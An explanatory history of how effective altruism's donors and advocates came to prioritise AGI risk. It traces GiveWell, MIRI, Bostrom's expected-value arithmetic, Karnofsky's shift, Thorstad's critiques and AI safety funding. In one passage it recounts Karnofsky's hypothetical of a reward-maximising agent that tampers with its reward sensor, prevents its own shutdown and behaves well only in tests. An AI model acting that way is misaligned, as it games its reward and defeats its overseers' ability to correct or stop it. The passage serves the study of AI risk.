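# Effective altruism and the idea of AGI risk: how donors and advocates shaped early AI safety

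## Effective altruism, AI safety and AGI before they met

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with the resources available. It got its name in 2011, and in its early years its members gave mainly to charities that fight poverty and disease in poor countries. AI safety is the field that seeks to prevent harm from AI systems. The people who started it were concerned with systems far more capable than any that existed at the time, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, sometimes in important ways.

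From about 2012 some of EA's leading figures and donors came to treat the risk from AGI as a top priority. They paid for research, recruited people to do it, put money into companies and advised governments. But worry about AGI is much older than EA, and people had founded organisations around it before EA had a name. For some years the two efforts existed at the same time, partly in the same university town, with different founders and aims.

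### From a drowning child to a vote on a name

In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give up a good deal of comfort to save lives abroad. Nearly everyone agrees that you should save a drowning child even if it ruins your clothes. Singer held that a child dying in a distant country has the same claim on you, because distance by itself makes no moral difference.

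Unlike someone who pulls a child from a pond, a person who gives to a charity usually cannot see whether the help worked, and the charity may achieve very little. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance in 2007 to found GiveWell, which publishes analyses of how well charities work, according to an AFP explainer carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard in October 2026. Existing ratings looked at things like overheads and executive pay. But a charity with low overheads can still spend its money on something useless, so GiveWell's founders asked how much good charities did.

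Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities. In the first year 64 people joined and pledged about $21 million in total. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd quietly opened 80,000 Hours, which extended the idea beyond donations by giving career advice.

Major funding arrived at about the same time. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist, launched a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his fortune. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which began as the body that chose where the money went. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main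 funder.

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how these organisations usually choose among causes. They consider the size of a problem, the chance of making headway on it, and how little effort others already devote to it. None of these criteria is specific to poverty. Malaria nets scored well because the disease kills many people and the nets are cheap, but any cause that scored higher could in principle displace them, and AI later became the main candidate.

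The name "effective altruism" came about because Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours needed an umbrella charity to employ staff, and the charity needed a name. People in the circle had been calling themselves "super-hardcore do-gooders", which was unsuitable for a charity. Seventeen of them voted on a list of options that used words such as "rational", "optimal", "evidence-based", "utilitarian" and "philanthropist", and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". MacAskill dates the vote to 3 December 2011 in his chapter *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, but his earlier account and the online *Timeline of effective altruism* both give 5 December. He had favoured the winning phrase, but he expected the Centre to be a legal shell with no public presence and thought the idea too abstract to catch on.

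The name caught on anyway, but not immediately. *A Name for a Movement?*, a March 2012 post by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, listed eight names then in use. Kaufman was leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". By February 2013 he had added that the community had settled on "Effective Altruism". Singer's TED talk on the subject, which went online that May, did much to establish the term.

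The phrase had already appeared in 2003, when a contributor who signed as Anand wrote a page headed "EffectiveAltruism" for the wiki of SL4, a mailing list for people interested in the technological singularity. The singularity is a moment when machines more intelligent than people begin to change the world faster than people can follow. Anand argued, as later effective altruists would, that giving to an AIDS charity is good, but that a less moving use of the money is preferable if it would help humanity more. The best example Anand knew of was work on the singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer at the centre of that circle, also used "effective altruist" once in 2007, and has said that calling him its inventor on that account would give him too much credit. It is hard to say whether any of the Oxford voters had picked up the phrase from this circle.

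### The older worry about machines

Anand's circle took up an older subject. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), published an essay on machines that learn. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, quotes his warning that as machines grow more efficient, the catastrophe "of the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". Wang interprets Wiener as fearing that machines able to exceed some of their designers' limits might resist human control and then reverse it.

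Five years later the British mathematician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then build a successor better than itself, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument also assumes that each round of improvement makes the next one possible without the gains dwindling to nothing, which people have argued over ever since.

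Wiener and Good raised the worry now called AGI risk roughly 50 years before DeepMind (2010) and OpenAI (2015) were founded, so it cannot have begun as publicity for those companies, though they may have used it that way later. No machine at the time posed such a risk, and for decades the worry was confined to essays.

In 2000 Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Taillandier and colleagues class it as a transhumanist organisation, meaning that its founders hoped to use technology to change the human condition fundamentally. The founders had greater hopes for advanced AI than almost anyone else, and their fears were correspondingly great. Wang, who is critical of the tradition, sees this tension between utopia and ruin as the distinguishing feature of the whole school.

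The technical problem that came out of this work, getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to, is now called alignment. It is different from the problem of making a system capable. A very capable system with the wrong goal is worse than an incapable one, and these writers argued that in the extreme case it might kill everyone.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher and transhumanist, studied that extreme case. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and led it until 2024. The institute studied existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI was one of several such risks.

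Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Taillandier and colleagues define it mildly, as the view that future welfare should count for significantly more in decisions about resources than it does now. Some EA writers have held a stronger form, that the long-run future matters more than anything else. A person can accept the mild form and reject the strong one, and can also worry about AI without accepting either, if they think the danger may come within their own lifetime.

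In 2009 Yudkowsky's essays moved to LessWrong, a website about how to reason well. The network of people around the site and his writings is called the rationalist community. It overlaps heavily with EA in members and ideas, and journalists often treat the two as one group, but they have different starting points. Being a rationalist doesn't require giving away a tenth of one's income, and an effective altruist can fund malaria nets for life without holding any opinion about AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and became an early donor to AI risk work, is part of the history of both groups.

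By the end of 2009 each side had its organisations, and two of them, the Future of Humanity Institute and Giving What We Can, were in Oxford. But the two sides did not yet agree. In 2011 Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute. He shared many of its more controversial views but doubted that its staff could do the job.

The two sides did share some confidence in people from outside a field. One effective altruist interviewed by Taillandier and colleagues said that hedge-fund people had started GiveWell, philosophers had started Giving What We Can, and Yudkowsky had dropped out of high school. "So, everybody is self-taught", the interviewee concluded, and thought people outside the movement were right to criticise it for this. By the time the movement turned to AI, its members were already used to reading up on a field and then judging its experts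 from outside.

Many people use "AI safety" in a different sense. Wang compares two American documents. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) treats safety much as an engineer would, as keeping harm from ordinary use, including discrimination, within acceptable limits. California's bill SB 1047 (2024) was aimed chiefly at models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. The second meaning comes from the tradition of Wiener, Good and Yudkowsky, and is the one EA's donors adopted.

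### Who counts as an effective altruist?

EA is a loose movement with no membership roll, so measuring its influence on AI requires deciding who belongs to it. At least four criteria are possible, and they often give different answers: what people call themselves, whose money they take or give, where they work, and whom they live with, marry and befriend.

Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a 2024 survey in which the movement's members were 68.8 percent male and 75 percent white, with an average age of 32.4, and 70 percent leaned left. These figures cover only people who fill in surveys about effective altruism, so they leave out a chief executive who shares the movement's ideas but doesn't identify as an effective altruist.

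If self-description determines who belongs to EA, then Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, does not. AFP reports that he says he is not part of EA, though it does not quote him.

By the other tests, Amodei seems closer to effective altruism. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) published a guest post in which he explained how he had chosen a charity for his 2009 donation after several long conversations with GiveWell's staff. He has publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge and once advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Karnofsky used to be his roommate and is now married to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky had joined the company's technical staff in January 2025 without any announcement.

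The denial is not necessarily false. Daniela Amodei has compared the position to overlapping with a political ideology without having a political affiliation, as many people do. A person can give to effective charities and have effective altruists in the family while disliking the movement's culture or doubting its philosophy.

But the denial is weak evidence, because there are strong reasons to make it whether or not it is true. Sam Bankman-Fried, once EA's most famous donor and an early investor in Anthropic, was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud in 2024. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Nolan and Forlini report that opponents of AI regulation attack EA to discredit wider anxiety about AI. These opponents benefit from defining EA broadly, because it lets them present a common worry as the doctrine of a sect, while a company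 that sells to governments benefits from a narrow definition.

The choice also changes the sums. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the company's valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, Transformer puts those pledges at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has given away in its whole history. So a decision about how to label seven people can make EA's financial weight look several times larger or smaller. (Pledges are not payments, of course, and the valuation may not last.)

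Defining EA too broadly groups together people who disagree. Singer, who supplied the movement's central argument, has expressed reservations about putting existential risk ahead of poverty. MIRI has received money from Open Philanthropy, but according to Transformer it is unlikely to receive much of what Anthropic's staff give away, since donors from the industry may prefer charities that do not threaten it. If everyone with a tie to EA counts, then EA is on both sides of several of the main disputes about AI, and saying that "EA" influenced the outcome tells us very little.

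Even a correct label would leave open counterfactual influence, the difference that a person or a grant made compared with what would have happened without it. Daniela Amodei remembers that her brother first became interested in AI in college, after reading *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. GiveWell did not yet exist. If her memory is right, his interest came from the older, transhumanist side of this history. Being interested in AI does not mean he was already worried about it, and EA may well have shaped what he later did with that interest, but anyone who credits the movement with his career needs to explain what it added.

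## The argument that moved effective altruists from poverty to AGI

The case for spending money on AGI risk begins with the same premises as the case for buying bed nets. It adds claims about the future and about machines, and people have disputed nearly all of these added claims.

One shared premise is impartial concern. Many effective altruists extend Singer's point about distance to time, so that a person born 500 years from now counts as much as a person alive today. The other is that options should be ranked by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people is worth 100 lives in expectation, so it ranks above saving 50 people for certain, even though it will probably save nobody.

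Donors who reason like this can fund projects that will probably fail, if the benefits of success would be large enough. They choose among such projects using the movement's usual tests of scale, neglectedness and tractability (the chance of making progress).

The test of scale then brings in the future. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* holds that civilisation's first priority should be to survive, because it can solve its other problems only if it does. Extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have followed, and there could be a great many.

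The last claim is that AGI could determine whether those lives happen. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* says that a machine that outthought people might gain a decisive advantage over them, and that if its behaviour were incompatible with human well-being, the result could be an existential catastrophe. The machine would not need to be conscious or malicious for this to happen. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) adds that such a system would plausibly be better than people at preserving itself and its goals. If so, anyone who influences its goals early on may influence everything that comes after.

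### Bostrom's example

Bostrom quantified the argument in 2013, and Thorstad (2023) reconstructs the calculation in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Suppose humanity never leaves Earth and a billion people live on it at any time for another billion years. That makes 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 future lives of 100 years each.

If a project lowers the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, the reduction is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8. With 10^16 future people, the project saves 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives in expectation, or 100 million.

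GiveWell estimated in 2021 that about $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving 100 million lives would cost $500 billion, so any project that achieved Bostrom's reduction in existential risk for less would be a better buy than nets.

But a project may fail. If N is the number of future lives, d the fall in the probability of extinction when the work succeeds, and p the chance that it succeeds, the expected number of lives saved is N × d × p. Here is what happens when d stays at 10^-8 and the other two change:

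| Future lives (N) | Chance that the work succeeds (p) | Expected lives saved | Cost of saving as many with bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | certain | 100 million | $500 billion |
| 10^16 | 1 in 100 | 1 million | $5 billion |
| 10^16 | 1 in a million | 100 | $500,000 |
| 10^10 | certain | 100 | $500,000 |
| 10^10 | 1 in 100 | 1 | $5,000 |
| 10^52 | 1 in 10^40 | 10,000 | $50 million |

Ten billion (10^10) is somewhat more than the number of people alive today. If only people alive today count, Bostrom's reduction saves at most 100 lives in expectation, and a project that cost more than $500,000 would save fewer lives per dollar than bed nets. With a reduction this small, nearly all of the value therefore comes from people who do not exist yet.

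The last row uses a much larger estimate of Bostrom's, which Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes. It assumes that people learn to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains in computers. With 10^52 lives at stake, a donor can assume an extremely small chance of success and the product is still enormous.

The numbers for nets are also more reliable, because researchers can compare deaths in places with and without them. Nobody has such data for d or p in the case of extinction, so those numbers are judgements that can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

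### Karnofsky's refusal

Karnofsky heard the argument early and did not accept it. In 2007 he met some of its advocates, who pointed him to an essay of about five pages in which Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should simply minimise existential risk. Karnofsky later recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that when he tried such arguments on friends, they felt that the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

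In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he doubted that donors could do much good by giving to the Singularity Institute (later MIRI).

In 2012 Karnofsky published his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post on LessWrong, where the Institute's supporters would see them. He first summarised the Institute's position as he understood it. An AGI would probably have a utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is, and would try to maximise it. It would be too powerful for anyone to stop. Unless its designers took great care to make the function "Friendly", meaning reasonably in harmony with what people want, the AGI would in effect wipe out humanity. The Institute therefore wanted to develop a theory of Friendliness before anyone built an AGI.

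Karnofsky argued that the theory would not make such a machine safe. Even if the Institute had a proof that its design was Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he put the probability of disaster at more than 90 percent. The proof might contain an error, the formal definition of safety might be wrong, or the machine might model the world incorrectly. He also argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them, and that by the Institute's own account a small error here would be fatal.

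Karnofsky's best-known objection was about "tool" AI, software that calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and then reports the answer. Google Maps, for example, considers many routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the user can take it or ask for another. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought practically all software could run as a tool, so people should expect AGI to be able to as well. He argued that a tool would be far safer than an agent and could help researchers work out how to build a safe agent. If he was right, the Institute was pushing people towards the more dangerous design.

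Yudkowsky had already argued in an earlier essay that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, since it has to plan what to learn and find good answers among a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it overlooked how ordinary software works. Others told him that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that security measures would be a better remedy.

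He also thought the scenario too specific, because specialised systems might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or nearly so.

The rest of the post criticized the Institute itself. Karnofsky wrote that it had few impressive endorsements, that it seemed reluctant to test itself against measurable goals, and that its staff appeared to believe without good evidence that they were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably serve the Institute's mission better than donating. The Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints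 were either correct or had not yet been answered clearly in writing.

In the same post, Karnofsky still called reducing extinction risks a relatively promising field for philanthropy. He suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside until better organisations came along.

### What changed his mind

Four years later, Karnofsky was an advocate for work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he says that the change in his views was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on it.

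Karnofsky changed his mind mostly because of what he learned about experts. In 2012 he had assumed that AI researchers ignored the Institute because they had strong counterarguments and had not bothered to write them down. His best guess was that they concerned tools and agents. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. Then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had a much warmer reception than he had predicted, and reports from a conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments did not exist. He decided that there was no established field whose members were the experts on this question.

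The tool argument also lost much of its force. Karnofsky saw no AI researchers using it. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. This method might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. The newer systems were also hard to interpret, whereas he had pictured a tool whose reasoning anyone could inspect. He still thought tools had some potential.

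Other changes were more personal. He had come to see effective altruists as the nearest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group, and he thought MIRI had become better run. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, though he considered his social circle a minor influence. He had also become more willing to support projects whose success couldn't be judged quickly, partly because he had found more successes of this kind in the history of philanthropy than he expected.

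If AI researchers had not thought about the risk, their silence was not evidence either way, and Karnofsky was right to stop treating it as evidence against the risk. But he still needed positive reasons for concern, which he set out in two posts in the spring of 2016.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He was only moderately confident in that figure, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1 percent. He relied less on surveys of researchers than on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He acknowledged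 that they were not a representative sample and that relying on them was risky.

The second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the three tests. Karnofsky rated the cause an outlier in importance because the stakes more than made up for a 10 percent chance that it would be relevant. He considered it neglected because most AI research had other aims. Tractability had been his biggest reservation, since work on a technology that might be more than a century away could easily be futile, but he now believed researchers could usefully start on some technical problems. One of his examples is a system that learns to play Atari games by maximising its score. A much more capable system of the same type, with access to the wider world, might discover that it could get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and preventing anyone from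 switching it off. It might also behave perfectly in every test, because it would not discover this option until it was out in the world.

Karnofsky's tone was very different from Bostrom's. He expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole, and his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall. He argued from a moderate probability of a very large event within 20 years, rather than from Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives.

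Karnofsky tried to check the argument with outsiders. Open Philanthropy asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not already know well, looking especially for sceptics, and got 25. About three-fourths were with senior researchers or tenure-track academics. It found fewer strong sceptics than expected, and most of the researchers seemed generally supportive. But most had not spent much time on the question, and a few prominent people who Open Philanthropy thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. The interviews therefore show little more than an absence of organised opposition. The people who had thought hardest about the subject were mostly effective altruists or close to them, and Karnofsky himself listed an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

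### A weekend at Google

The conference Effective Altruism Global met at a Google campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist sympathetic to the movement, attended and came away worried. In an article reposted in part in NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he wrote that effective altruism had begun mostly as a movement against global poverty and was turning into a way to fund computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse.

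According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), part of his complaint was that white men from the technology industry dominated the movement and that its ideas had come to reflect their class position and interests. This may explain why the argument for focusing on AGI found an audience, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

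He also objected to the logic. When he raised doubts about AI work, people commonly responded that even a minuscule chance of reducing the risk outweighs anything that could be done about poverty, because 10^52 future people are at stake. In an excerpt in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), he answers that the same logic could justify almost anything. If a wizard offered to prevent human extinction with a spell for a small fee, he would almost certainly be lying. But by this logic you ought to pay him, because any probability above zero outweighs the fee when multiplied by a large enough number of lives.

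Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) retells Bostrom's 2009 version, in which a stranger in a dark alley asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return. Pascal calculates the expected value and hands over the wallet. Nearly everyone thinks he made a mistake, but it is surprisingly hard to say which step was wrong.

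Members of the movement replied quickly. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* disputed some of his facts and his background research. *Effective altruism is a big tent* said that the movement should take his criticisms seriously, but that it had always been about challenging received wisdom, whatever the cause.

The better reply is that the case for AI work doesn't need tiny probabilities. Karnofsky had made Matthews's objection himself in 2012, when he called the appeal to "even a chance" a form of Pascal's mugging and noted that the Singularity Institute's most prominent people rejected it too. By 2016 he had found that key staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute generally expected to give positive arguments for probabilities of at least 1 or 10 percent. Both he and Matthews had met supporters who did argue from infinitesimal chances, so the objection applied to some supporters, but it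 didn't address the strongest case for the work.

A rough calculation shows how well the stronger case holds up without counting future people. It combines Karnofsky's 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years with a one-in-twenty chance that such AI would kill everyone, which is an illustrative figure and not his. The risk over 20 years is then 0.5 percent, or 40 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. A programme that removed a thousandth of this risk would save 40,000 lives in expectation, as many as $200 million spent on bed nets. If it removed only a millionth, it would save 40 lives, and $200,000 spent on nets would save the same number.

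So the reply answers only half of the objection. A danger can be quite likely even if a particular grant is very unlikely to reduce it. The fact that earthquakes happen, for example, isn't a reason to fund someone who claims he can stop them. With the wizard, both the danger and the chance of preventing it are tiny. With AI, a donor may think the probability of danger is 10 percent and still have almost no idea how likely a grant is to help, which is why Karnofsky had worried for so long about tractability.

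The conference is weak evidence of what effective altruists in general believed in 2015. People who travel to a Google campus for a weekend are not a random sample of the movement, which also includes people who quietly donate to malaria charities. Opinion was divided even at the conference, where the blogger Jeff Kaufman gave a talk, *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), arguing that effective altruists should put poverty first. The way the movement was changing is clearer in retrospect. In a 2022 article excerpted in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*, Matthews contrasted a small clique of philosophy enthusiasts who gave away modest incomes with the multibillion-dollar complex he now saw, whose members hoped to influence world history.

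### Thorstad's corrections

Matthews criticized the use of very small probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, criticized other parts of the calculation in a 2023 paper. He accepted for the sake of argument that future people count fully and that more happy lives are better than fewer, but questioned whether Bostrom's small reduction in risk is really small.

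Bostrom's 10^-8 is a reduction in the probability that humanity goes extinct at any point in the next billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − r)^10,000,000. This reaches 10^-8 only if r is no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6, but the difference doesn't affect his point). Many longtermists put the risk in the present century at 15 to 20 percent. On these assumptions, the apparently small reduction requires making every century roughly 100,000 times safer than this one, including centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

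A more natural assumption is that a project lowers only this century's risk by 10^-8. If the population stays at Bostrom's one billion people with lives of 100 years, and the risk stays at 20 percent per century, humanity can expect only about five more centuries, or 5 billion lives. The project then saves 50 people instead of 100 million, and bed nets could save as many for $250,000.

Thorstad's second correction concerns background risk, the danger from everything that a project does not address. He applied it to a 2017 model of engineered pathogens and other biological threats by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. In the model, $250 billion buys a 1 percent relative reduction in the risk of a biological catastrophe. On its most favourable assumptions, this costs between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. But a world that escapes a pandemic can still perish from something else.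 When Thorstad added a total risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. It rose to between $250 and $1,000 when he counted only the risk reduction in a single century. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

In his formula, the benefit is roughly proportional to the risk removed, divided by the square of the total risk. The benefit of removing one danger therefore falls to a quarter if the others grow enough to double the total risk. This result is awkward for people who argue that existential risk deserves attention because it is so high.

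His third correction is to Bostrom's assumption that a billion people would be alive at any time. Standard demographic models give a significant chance that the number will fall well below that.

Thorstad (2024) argued in the *Ethics* version of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the corrected value might be low enough to threaten the case for this kind of work. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) was still defending the original argument in December 2025, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*.

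The calculation depends heavily on whether the risk stays high. Some longtermists believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the danger will fall permanently to a very low level. Thorstad mostly sets this possibility aside in his paper. If it is true, most of the 10^16 lives come back into the calculation for anyone who helps humanity through this century. AGI is one of the few things that might make the risk fall this way, since a friendly and very powerful system could perhaps protect people from all the other dangers. But that claim is about machines that do not exist, and it needs its own evidence. The version of the case that counts only people alive today avoids this problem because it does not rely on the distant future, though it does assume that AGI is near and that the work makes a difference.

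## Who paid for early AI safety, and on what terms

For its first 15 years, AI safety depended on a handful of private donors. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, name Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, as the lead donor to the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). The Institute was small enough that a gift of $200,000 would have covered more than a third of its 2009 budget. Thiel was its lead donor by about 2010, when Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of DeepMind. The field therefore had its first large donor before effective altruism had a name.

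Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer, became the field's second-largest regular donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began making grants in 2019, gives away mostly his money. Its AI safety grants came to about $30 million in 2023. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which classifies 89 recipients based on their websites, puts the fund's 2025 total at $34 million, of which 86 percent, or about $29 million, went to AI.

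In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded to reduce risks from advanced AI. Musk's gift was about 18 times the Singularity Institute's 2009 budget. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz gave the Future of Life Institute $1 million around 2015, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

Their grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, soon became the largest funder. Karnofsky built up its AI programme from 2016, and Campos and Schiff put its grants for the field at $330 million by 2023. The money went to academic research, conferences, fellowships and new organisations, as well as to the two oldest, MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The median grant was about $257,000, but a few very large ones raised the average to $1.67 million.

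Some of the largest gifts came from cryptocurrency. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation with a face value of $665 million, about twice the total that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by 2023. But selling that much of a cryptocurrency drives down its price. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* assumes in one estimate that the institute could get perhaps $300 million for the donation and would spend it over ten years.

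The FTX Future Fund also gave away cryptocurrency money, in this case from Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange. It opened in February 2022 and, judging by its own list, had granted about $32 million for AI safety by August. The nonprofit Ought got $5 million to build a research assistant called Elicit, and Lionel Levine of Cornell University got $1.5 million for work on the theory of alignment. Another $250,000 went to a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people.

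FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The administrators of a bankrupt company can demand back payments it made shortly before it failed, to share among its creditors. Many recipients had to return grants dated after 11 August, and a charity that had already spent its grant on salaries was worse off than one that had never received anything. Other grantees had made plans around grants that the Fund promised but never paid, so even the $32 million may be too high.

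### The sums

The table gives estimates of what the main funders spent on AI safety. A dash marks a year without a comparable estimate.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | – | $46M | $63.6M | $400M | $1,000M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | $30M | $13.2M | $35M | $30M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | – | $4.3M | $4M | – | – |
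| FTX Future Fund | $32M | closed | closed | closed | closed |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | – | $60M | $350M |
| Macroscopic | – | – | – | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | – | – | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | – | – | – | $6M | $6M |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | – | $0 | $250M |

The figures up to 2024 are totals of publicly listed grants judged to concern AI safety. SFF, for example, gave $19.86 million in 2024, of which *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $13.2 million as AI safety funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave $6.67 million in 2023, and the estimate assumes that roughly two-thirds went to AI safety.

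The later figures are rougher and come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest published in July 2026. Its compiler calculated the $400 million for Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) by adding up public grants from two of the funder's funds, and did not know how much it had given privately. According to the bulletin's footnotes, the $1 billion for 2026 comes from a post by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012. SFF's $35 million for 2025 seems to include grants to other causes, and its 2026 figure is the midpoint of a planned range of $20 million to $40 million.

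Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors on where to give. The total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and the compiler doubled the increase to cover the whole year. The least certain entry is the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, which is a guess at how much of its 2026 giving will go to AI safety. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes that year.

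Coefficient Giving's spending probably grew between 2024 and 2025, since the bulletin forecasts that it will more than double in 2026. The 2025 figure is six times the 2024 figure, but this ratio isn't a growth rate, because different people compiled the two figures and counted different sets of grants. The table also counts some money twice, because funders give to one another.

### How a grant comes about

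Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research, though it also takes applications. It promises applicants a decision within six weeks on money for career changes and within three months on training programmes. In 2026 it also issued *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start projects on problems "that no one owns". In a case like this, the funder identifies the gap before the organisation that will fill it exists.

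A staff member called the grant investigator then examines the case, consulting technical advisers and sometimes outside reviewers, and has to judge both the people and the work. This takes a lot of labour. The bulletin estimates that about 70 of Coefficient Giving's staff work on AI safety, and it counts 226 public grants in 2025, or about three per person.

After awarding a grant, Open Philanthropy usually published the amount, the date, the purpose and some of its reasons. These pages are unusually frank for a foundation, but they are not independent. Open Philanthropy says on the page about its 2017 grant to MIRI that the grant investigator and MIRI's staff both reviewed the text before publication.

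SFF uses the S-process, in which several evaluators each draw a curve for every applicant showing how much good each further dollar would do. They then take turns giving money to whatever they value most at that point, as thezvi explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*.

Suppose one evaluator thinks the first $100,000 for charity A would do 10 units of good and the next $100,000 would do 4. For charity B, her estimates are 6 and 2. On her first turn, she gives $100,000 to A. A second evaluator, who prefers B, then gives B its first $100,000. On her next turn, the first evaluator gives another $100,000 to A, because she thinks it would do 4 units of good there and only 2 at B. If the second evaluator had not paid for B's first $100,000, the first would have. The evaluators can therefore disagree about the charities without paying twice for the same thing.

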